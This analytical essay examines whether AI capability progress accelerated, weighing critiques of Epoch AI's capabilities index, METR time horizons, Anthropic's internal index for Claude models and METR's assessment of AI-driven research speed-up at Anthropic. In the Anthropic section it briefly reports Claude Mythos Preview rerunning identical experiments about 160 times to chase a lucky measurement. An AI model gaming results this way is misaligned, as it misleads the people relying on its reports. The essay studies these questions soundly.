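A change of scale can create or remove a speed-up only if it stretches one part of the scale more than another. Changing the zero point or the unit doesn't do this, so the ratio between any two gains stays the same.

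The ECI is vulnerable to such a change because the slow and fast trends cover different parts of the scale. In Epoch AI's September data, the record-setting non-reasoning models score between 126.2 and 137.6 and the reasoning models between 136.6 and 162.5, an overlap of one point. The graph would therefore look almost the same whether reasoning models improve faster or points above 137 are easier to gain.

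Timing different groups of models over the same stretch of the scale can separate the two explanations. The leading models took 18 months to get from GPT-4's 126.2 to o1-mini's 136.6. Models with freely downloadable weights passed 126.2 in July 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and 136.6 in January 2025, with DeepSeek-R1. They covered the same stretch in six months, so unequal steps can't explain the difference.

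This result also depends on GPT-4. If we instead measure the leaders' time from Claude 3 Opus, which scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-4 and came out almost a year later, they too needed just over six months. Followers can also copy methods that the leaders have already shown to work.

### The case against any scale of capability

The fullest version of the objection is Lewis's *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* (2026). The argument runs roughly as follows:

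1. To say how fast AI is improving, we need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of capability.
2. Existing measures record something related to capability, such as success on benchmark questions, rather than capability itself.
3. A loosely related measure can still rank models correctly, but it gets the sizes of the gaps right only if the relation is almost exact.
4. Nobody has shown that the relation is that close for benchmark scores, the ECI, time horizons or text prediction.
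5. These measures can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not how quickly capability is rising.

School tests illustrate the third premise. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than one who gets 4, but calling the first pupil 50% better would be absurd.

Lewis argues that the size of each step on the ECI comes from the assumed S-curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. The formula also requires every benchmark's curve to have the same shape once we shift and stretch it. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks should all behave alike. Without a shared shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

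Time horizons have a natural unit and a true zero, but measuring progress in minutes leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so by this measure that single upgrade was a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the upgrade was a step of 1.3, compared with 6.4 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which seems much more sensible.

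One reason to prefer doublings, according to Lewis, is that the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them, and a more capable person is faster by some constant factor. On tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, for instance, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a particular kind of worker. But if we take logarithms because the results look more sensible, we are choosing the scale by intuition.

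### One flaw behind two speed-ups?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes the change in the ECI as consistent with a similar one in METR's time horizons. Lewis suspects that both changes come from the same measurement problem. Each series joins older tests to newer ones that separate models more sharply. The best models moved from the older tests to the newer ones at about the time reasoning models arrived.

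In the ECI, the join falls around the start of 2024. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that keeps the fitted values small.

METR's collection combines very short software actions, which make up roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks, with longer projects. A long task is something like a chain of short actions in which one mistake can spoil the result. If a model's success rate on a single action rises from 98% to 99%, its chance of completing 50 in a row rises from 36% to 61%. Steady improvement can therefore look slow on short tasks and fast on long ones. The share of METR's tasks that models solve does start to climb faster at about 25%, close to where the short actions end and the longer projects begin.

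Lewis also points out that, oddly, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon falls by about a quarter if we count the short tasks it failed as successes. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This suggests that one curve doesn't describe short and long tasks equally well.

WeirdML fits this explanation, since it is a single benchmark with a gentle slope and no join, and it showed no speed-up. The mathematics index fits less clearly. Only one of its main components, MATH, dates from before 2024, and MATH's slope is 30 to 40% gentler than the others'. Lewis thinks the bend in that index looks smaller than the ECI's, but admits that this may be wishful thinking.

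This is a good reason not to treat the ECI and the time horizon as independent evidence. It is weaker evidence that there was no speed-up, and Lewis calls the account far from conclusive. The ECI formula gives each benchmark its own slope, so a test that separates models more sharply doesn't automatically raise their scores. METR's formula has no separate slope for short tasks, so the objection applies more strongly to the time horizon. But Fithian's re-analysis points the other way. It suggests that gains on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes came easily, which would hide part of a later speed-up.

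### How far the S-curve fixes the steps

If the ECI formula is right, the spacing of scores on its scale is not arbitrary. Under the formula, the logarithm of a model's odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), rises in a straight line with capability on every benchmark. Shifting the capability scale or stretching it evenly keeps those lines straight, but any other change bends them.

We can partly check whether two benchmarks share the same shape by plotting models' log-odds on one against their log-odds on the other. If they do, the points should form a straight line, apart from noise. Epoch AI publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark with the actual scores. Lewis thinks some benchmarks look more S-shaped than others and that the data are too sparse and noisy to single out this particular curve.

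The September lines rise by 6.4 and then 14.2 points a year. For a distorted scale to explain the whole speed-up, a point above about 137 would have to be worth only 0.45 of a point below it. On a scale corrected for this, scores on a benchmark with a difficulty of 137 would climb from 12% to 50% over the same distance as from 50% to 99%. Such a lopsided curve should be visible if enough models on both sides of 137 have taken the test. A distortion would be harder to see if it were spread over 20 or 30 points, or if it only reduced the speed-up from 2.2 times to 1.5. Unequal steps in the scale could therefore plausibly account for part of the speed-up, but accounting for all of it would take a large distortion.

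Even a perfect fit would not settle Lewis's second premise, because every benchmark score would be exactly the same if true capability were the square root of the fitted number. The scale measures success at benchmark questions, and Epoch AI's comparison of WeirdML and ARC-AGI showed that it does not measure even that uniformly.

The scale also predicts measures that didn't go into it, above all the time horizon, and this is another argument in its defence. However, the ECI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the horizon, and the match doesn't show whether the horizon or its logarithm has equal steps. The logarithm also rises almost in a straight line with the share of METR's tasks that a model solves, with each doubling of the horizon matching a rise of about 6 percentage points. The comparison is therefore largely between two summaries of test scores.

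Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear and says that a jump from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI. A doubled slope on the ECI therefore need not mean that anything else is improving twice as fast.

### Tests of the scale

Ho and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the S-curve by replacing it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%:

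score(m, b) = α_b × (C_m − D_b), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The two versions fitted about equally well, and both typically missed a score by about 10 percentage points. The cut-off line had a slightly higher R² (0.868, versus 0.864 for the S-curve), but the S-curve was better by 18 points on the Akaike information criterion.

The choice can still affect a trend. Suppose the best model's score on one benchmark rises by 20 percentage points a year, and we scale both versions to start and end at the same capability.

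| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Capability, cut-off line | −2.20 | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Capability, S-curve | −2.20 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 2.20 |

On the cut-off line, capability rises by 1.10 every year. On the S-curve, the yearly gains are 1.35, 0.85, 0.85 and 1.35, so progress slows and then becomes 60% faster. With dozens of benchmarks of different difficulty, models always score near the middle of the range on some, so these distortions should largely cancel. The distortions matter most when the leading models have mid-range scores on few benchmarks.

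Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale barely changed the estimates. This is reassuring about the calculation, but it provides almost no evidence for or against acceleration, because an anchor sets only the scale's zero and unit. Including models with only three benchmark scores added outliers but left the overall picture similar.

Removing benchmarks is a more relevant test. Ho and colleagues dropped a random subset of the benchmarks 100 times and recalculated how fast capability rose each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The estimated average speed of progress therefore doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks.

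But a stable average rate doesn't imply a stable speed-up. The period from GPT-4 to GPT-5 includes about thirteen months at Ho and colleagues' slower rate and sixteen at their faster one, for an average of 0.54 units a year. A constant rate of 0.54 would give the same average with no speed-up. Removing benchmarks could therefore have erased the speed-up in many of the 100 trials without changing the reported result.

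Nobody appears to have published a test that searches for the bend again with the cut-off line or whole benchmarks removed. Ho and colleagues repeated the search only with older data added. Epoch AI came closer in September by refitting its two slopes in 500 resampled versions of the ECI. But all 500 versions draw on the same collection of benchmarks, use the same S-curve and keep the same split between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

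A reader of Lewis's essay suggested two such checks, using other curves and scoring each model only on benchmarks older than it. Even Lewis, the main critic of the scale, guessed that the speed-up would remain with other curves and shrink only mildly with the older benchmarks.

### From exam questions to code and agents

The benchmarks changed a great deal in the years around the speed-up. Ho and colleagues list 39 with release dates but say they used 38. The table sorts the 39 by what they mainly test, though a few would fit in two rows.

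| Main subject | Released before 2024 | Released in 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language, knowledge and everyday reasoning | 14 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 2 |
| Programming | 0 | 6 |
| Agents, computer use, games and hacking | 0 | 7 |
| Images, video and visual puzzles | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **17** | **22** |

Two of the 17 older benchmarks and 15 of the 22 newer ones test mathematics, programming or agent tasks. These are the skills developers can train most easily with reinforcement learning.

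A shift like this can make a composite rise faster even when no single skill speeds up. In the invented example below, knowledge rises by 1 unit a year and reasoning by 2. Benchmark makers test knowledge up to year 3 and reasoning from then on, and the two scales give the same score in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
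| Reasoning | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Index with changing tests | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Index with an equal mix throughout | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

The index with changing tests starts rising twice as fast in year 3, while the index with a fixed mix rises by 1.5 every year. Fitting all models together, as Epoch AI does, doesn't remove this problem, because most models have scores only on the tests that were popular when they came out.

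Epoch AI's mathematics index also sped up, even though it contains only mathematics, and this is the best evidence that the mix of benchmarks didn't produce the whole speed-up. The index did move from school competitions towards research problems, but it had no switch from knowledge to reasoning as large as the ECI's. The jump that came with reasoning models doesn't depend on the mix either, since o1 beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on the same mathematics exam.

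The mix of benchmarks matters more for how widely the speed-up applies. If reasoning was always improving faster than knowledge, the ECI may have sped up because it started to measure reasoning. The speed-up would then come from a change in the index, though perhaps a sensible one. Lewis accepts that reasoning may matter more at higher levels of ability, in which case the newer tests would be measuring the right thing.

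### Training for the test

Developers can also raise scores by training for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues assumed that developers optimise for the tests they report, so they looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had published at least one result with benchmarks on which none had.

They chose nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks with results for many models, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. They then estimated every model's capability from each group. Both groups need a shared benchmark to anchor the scale, so they repeated the calculation with each benchmark as the anchor and averaged the results.

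Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about 3 ECI points, or two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. The p-value (the share of random splits with a gap at least as large) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. By the usual standard of 0.05, the gap is not evidence of optimisation.

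The test isn't good evidence that there is no effect, either. With only 19 benchmarks, it could easily miss a moderate effect. The grouping is also crude, because a developer can train for a benchmark without reporting a score on it, and training aimed at a reported coding test may raise scores on an unreported one just as much. The test would miss any effect that is equally strong in both groups.

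The test also compares score levels, not rates of progress. Optimisation that always added the same amount to scores would not change the trend. It could make progress seem faster after April 2024 only if its effect had grown since then. If the whole gap of 0.12 units had built up between then and GPT-5, it would have added 0.09 units a year, about a quarter of the increase in slope. The rest would need another explanation. WeirdML, the measure without a speed-up, belongs to the unreported group, which is a small warning sign.

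Contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in the training data, is a related problem. The same amount of contamination can distort results more on a very hard test than on an easier one. Suppose a model has memorised 5% of the answers. If it would otherwise have scored 50%, it now scores 52.5%, which is equivalent to a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 ECI points on benchmarks with slopes like those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML. If it would otherwise have scored 5%, it now scores 9.75%, which is equivalent to a gain of 3 to 9 points with the same slopes.

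The ECI combines many tests, which limits the effect of a flaw in any one of them. Epoch AI's own benchmark runs and independent leaderboards reduce the effect of selective reporting by developers, but they don't help if a model has already seen the answers. Epoch AI acknowledges that optimisation for benchmarks can make the ECI overestimate some models, and Ho and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate contamination from other kinds of optimisation.

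### More computation for each answer

Reasoning models use more computation on each question, and Epoch AI lists this among the changes that happened over the same few months. Whether this distorts the ECI depends on what we want to know. A model that needs an hour of computation to solve a problem has still solved it, but part of the rise in the ECI may come from using more computation per answer rather than from getting better answers with the same amount. Tracking scores over time with a fixed amount of computation per question would separate the two.

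Another, smaller effect is purely statistical. Many recent models have several effort settings, and *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that Epoch AI takes the best score on each benchmark. If a model has four equally good settings and each result has a random error of 3 percentage points, the best of the four will on average be about 3 percentage points too high. For scores near the middle of a benchmark's range, this adds 0.6 to 1.5 ECI points. Older models usually had only one setting, so their scores were not inflated in this way. The effect would produce a small jump when the extra settings appeared, but no lasting increase in slope.

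### The top of the scale

The newest models are the hardest to place on the scale, because Ho and colleagues' method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. The first model to do well on such a test therefore gets too high a score, which raises the end of the trend and can look like a new acceleration. Once more models reach mid-range scores on the test, its estimated difficulty should fall, and so should the early leader's score.

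Epoch AI's estimates for Gemini 3 Pro show how large such corrections can be. The model's score was 154.0 in December 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and 153.1 by September 2026, with an interval from 151.3 to 155.1. The 0.9-point drop is too small to affect the 2024 bend, but the top of the interval fell by more than 3 points. A claim that progress changed within the last few months could depend on an error of that size.

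### Human experts as a yardstick

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to give the ECI's units a meaning by adding groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as if they were AI models, using published human scores on the same benchmarks.

| Group | Capability units | When the leading models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
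| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

GPT-5 scores 2.81 in this version, between a single expert and a committee. The Policy Lab's forecast for top performers (95% interval May 2027 to March 2028) assumes a constant rate, so it provides no evidence on whether the rate is changing.

The first three groups are almost exactly one unit apart, which makes the scale look more orderly than it is. Most groups have only two to four scores. The 40% score for skilled generalists on MATH comes from one doctoral student in computer science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, people with PhD-level training in other fields scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

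The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks are included. The Policy Lab left out 8 of the 38, mostly tests of common sense that are easy for people but have been hard for AI models. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts. This happened because researchers had mainly tested ordinary people on the common-sense tasks and experts on difficult science, and the formula gave a lot of credit for tasks that AI models fail.

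The later version with four separate skills avoids that contradiction, but it gives a different answer for each skill. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists on agent work, and below experts on abstract puzzles. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports no sign of slowing in its recent trends and says agent work seems to be accelerating. However, the human groups' positions on the agent-work axis are based on a handful of measurements, and four of the ten runs placed them well below where the other six did. Human reference points make a level easier to understand, but they don't show that moving from generalist to expert is as big a step as moving from average to generalist.

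### Predicting text

Researchers can also measure language models without exam questions. Given a passage of text, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. In principle, researchers could score every model since GPT-2 on the same text, so they would not need to link old tests to new ones.

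The choice of scale still matters, though. If perplexity falls from 20 to 10 to 5 in successive years, progress seems to slow, because the yearly improvement shrinks from 10 to 5. But the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, falls by 0.69 both times, so on that scale progress is steady. Lewis compares prediction to reaction time in people, which has a proper unit and is related to intelligence. Yet nobody thinks that reacting twice as fast makes a person twice as clever.

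The measure recently became part of a policy debate. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to measure this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

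Kaplan's first objection is especially serious for measuring acceleration. Reasoning models improved largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions rather than good predictions of ordinary text. A perplexity series could therefore continue in a straight line through 2024 and not show the speed-up seen in benchmark scores.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends replacing the single number by tracking particular milestones, comparing sample outputs from old and new models, and measuring how much people use AI and what they will pay for it. Lewis also considers economic measures the least bad option, because a change in income or employment matters in itself. However, these measures respond slowly and depend on much besides AI's ability. In 2025 and 2026, as time horizons grew from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software developers went from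 finding a 20% loss of productivity with AI to finding a 20% gain, with many caveats.

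## Can one new model show that the trend has changed again?

Researchers needed more than a year of scores to establish that progress had sped up in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the trend for its own models had bent upwards again, mostly because of one model. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored well above the trend line of earlier Claude models.

### Anthropic's version of the index

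Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduces the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, which uses Epoch AI's method and adds Anthropic's own data. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. Only a few models and tests link Anthropic's internal results to the public ones, so comparisons between Claude models and other developers' models are uncertain. Comparisons among Claude models are more certain because Anthropic ran many of the same internal tests on them.

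Anthropic looks for a change of pace by fitting a line with one bend to the Claude models that set a new high for the company, using each model's best configuration. It places the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, rather than searching for the best date, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

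Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to check that the ratio was reasonably stable. It worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since a different but equally sensible set could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, so its score had a wide margin of error.

### Why the ratio depends on where the bend is

The two ratios look like a disagreement about how large the change was, but they come from the same jump. Suppose the new model is e points above the old line, the old slope is b points a year, and the bend is d years before the new model. If the old line passes through the model at the bend, then:

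slope ratio = 1 + e / (b × d)

The ratio grows without limit as the bend approaches the last point, because the excess e is divided by the time between them. We can use figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced. A straight line through Anthropic's eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it.

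| Time from the bend to the new model | Slope after the bend | Slope ratio | Extra slope if the new score is 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 4 months | 31 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 6 months | 25 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 12 months | 19 | 1.4 | 2 |

Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 a little over four months before it, so the first two rows roughly reproduce Anthropic's ratios. They don't match exactly, partly because Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each system card.

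The release date matters as much as the score. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. If Anthropic had announced a model with the same score that day, the ratio with the bend at Opus 4.6 would have been about 11. If it had waited until early September, the model would have been on the old trend line, with no bend. The most useful summary is therefore that Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend.

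### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic had a particular reason to measure this because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as models become more capable, includes a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic accepted that its trend had steepened but concluded, for four reasons, that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said AI had not helped them significantly. This is the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic keeps the details secret.

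Another reason was that a model's score reflects the research that produced it, so any help from AI came from earlier and weaker models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research could appear only in its successors' scores. This reasoning is sound, and it means that a model's score is never evidence of how much that model speeds up research.

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. It thought that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

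Anthropic found that some early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview were overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic also gave examples of poor research habits. After one optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

### The next Claude models

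The models released after Mythos Preview gave a mixed picture.

| Model | Released in 2026 | AECI (95% interval) | Position relative to the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | – | 5.8 points above |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | – | 1.0 point above |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | – | On the line |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | Above |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | Above |

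The slope ratio counts only models that set a record, so Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which scored lower than Mythos Preview, did not affect it. This rule makes sense for measuring Anthropic's best model, but it keeps a high score in the calculation while excluding later models on the old trend line.

Opus 4.7 also came out too soon to show whether Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research, only 51 days after staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview. Opus 5 came out five months after they started. In its system card, Anthropic called Opus 5 the first Opus-class model to score above the trend, but did not see this as a further change in slope. Anthropic also reported no jump in its internal measures of how much AI was speeding up research.

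From June to July, Anthropic's best AECI score rose by only 0.8 points. That is a rate of about 6 points a year, less than half the old trend, but the interval around each score is more than 8 points wide. So we can't tell from these two models whether the pace stayed high or dropped. A one-off jump in the spring would fit their scores about as well as a lasting change in slope.

### The public index in 2026

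Epoch AI's September table has no score for Mythos Preview, so it can't be used to check the jump directly. The nearest comparison is Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend line for reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year.

The same model can be above Anthropic's trend but on the industry trend because Anthropic had been slightly behind the industry. In February, Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below the industry trend line on the public index. Over the next four months, Anthropic's best public score rose by 7.5 points, while the trend line rose by 4.8. On the public index, part of what looked like a new acceleration inside Anthropic was the company catching up with the leaders.

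No model in the table beat Fable 5 over the following two months. The closest were Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. By 13 August the trend line had reached 164.5, two points above the record. The record always falls behind a rising line until somebody releases a better model, so this gap alone didn't show a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra set a new record of 166 in September, 86 days after Fable 5. Two earlier gaps between records were longer, at 96 days between o1-mini and o1 and 104 days between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

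Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November is harder to reconcile with the line, which gives about 168. The 6-point gap is about five months of progress, similar to Mythos Preview's gap on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setter in early November ran from about 164 to 174, so the score was at the very top of the interval. If the line still holds, about one record-setter in 20 should score above the interval. At the recent rate of 13 records in 21 months, that would happen about once every two and a half years.

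Epoch AI changed its method a few days before it published that score, and the change may explain part of the gap. But the interval is also wide because it allows for uncertainty in the whole scale, and by our calculation the 13 record-setters were typically only about 1.2 points from the line. If refitting the old scores leaves the line where it was, Fable 5.2 will be the most surprising model since the first reasoning models.

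### How well have past extrapolations worked?

A surprising model is easier to judge if we know how accurate simple forecasts have been. Ho and colleagues' November 2025 analysis gives three rates to test, in capability units: the average rate, the rate before April 2024 and the rate after it. We can project each rate forward from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025.

| Rate (units a year) | Forecast for 7 August 2026 | Forecast for 3 September 2026 |
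|---|---|---|
| 0.352, the slope before April 2024 | 158.4 | 159.0 |
| 0.55, the average | 163.1 | 164.1 |
| 0.689, the slope after April 2024 | 166.4 | 167.6 |
| **Actual record** | **162.5** | **166** |

In August, the average rate predicted the record almost exactly. Four weeks later, GPT-6 Astra had raised the record to halfway between the forecasts from the average and faster rates, so we shouldn't read much into a forecast that is accurate on one day. But the slowest rate's forecast was too low on both dates. And if the average rate had doubled right after GPT-5, the record would have reached about 176 by August, far above what the leading models scored.

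Forecasts from 2024 did worse. Ho and colleagues tested one that extended the trend from September 2024, and it was slightly too low. A forecast based only on the five ECI records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 misses by much more. The line through those records rises by 2.3 points a year and gives about 131 for August 2025, which is 19 points below GPT-5's score.

Both forecasts were straight lines that fitted the scores available at the time. The earlier one failed because o1 introduced a new approach, while the later one did well because developers kept using the same broad approach. A year of accurate extrapolation is therefore weak evidence that the trend will hold for another year, particularly if AI has begun to speed up AI research.

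### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of that possibility is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark scores, computing budgets, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

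METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported this conclusion by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But as Bot Mutiny notes, METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

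The main published evidence is again the AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

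We can check this roughly against the public scores. Anthropic's best model gained 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5, it gained 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. If we measure to Claude Opus 5 instead, which came six weeks later, the rate is 18.0 points a year, 1.4 times as fast. So Anthropic seems to have sped up on the public index too, but by somewhat less than METR's main estimate.

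METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that these scores rule out a single step up at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged pace, a reading that the public models alone would allow. He says the unreleased models also raise the slope ratio to 1.9, from the 1.7 in a recent Claude Haiku system card.

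It is still possible that the trend both jumped and steepened. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so a jump when Anthropic moved up a size would not be surprising. dprkay also points out that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.7 points of them. They may be other versions of the same models, in which case they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

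### Was AI the cause?

A steeper slope doesn't show what caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation. But outsiders can't follow METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

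The critic nostalgebraist argues instead that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. When OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, nobody credited AI coding agents, which were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist attributes that speed-up to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and sees no reason why Anthropic's similar, later one should have a different cause. This would also explain why the ratio drops to 1.4 once other developers are included, since OpenAI would already have had its speed-up by October 2025. It can't explain why METR's staff, who had seen the internal data, thought otherwise.

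Anthropic's statements moved closer to METR's view during the year. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

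In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. That can be true even if METR is right. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

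AI improves through more computing power and through better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. If each contributes half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. Researchers therefore have to work nine times as fast for methods to improve three times as fast.

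Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the observed fourfold one. This implies that extra research labour helps much less than a square root would suggest, with an exponent of about 0.3 in the simple model instead of 0.5. The table compares the two exponents, assuming that methods account for half of progress.

| Researchers work this much faster | Overall pace, exponent 0.5 | Overall pace, exponent 0.3 |
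|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 9 times | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 times | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 40 times | 3.7 | 2.0 |

According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now report working about 12 times as fast with the company's internal models. That speedup would be enough to double the pace of progress with an exponent of 0.5, but not with 0.3. Nobody outside the company has good evidence on which exponent is closer to the truth.

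The 12-fold figure is also uncertain. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR also noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

Records of actual work avoid that problem but raise others. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates the implied gain in research output, which is more than twofold in every model tried. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, a twofold gain would raise the overall pace by only 10 or 20% in the table above.

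### What a feedback loop would look like in an index

If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, the slope of an index should keep rising. The rise should appear first at the companies with the best internal models, and in unreleased models before public ones. It should also be delayed, because a model has to change how people work before that work can produce another model.

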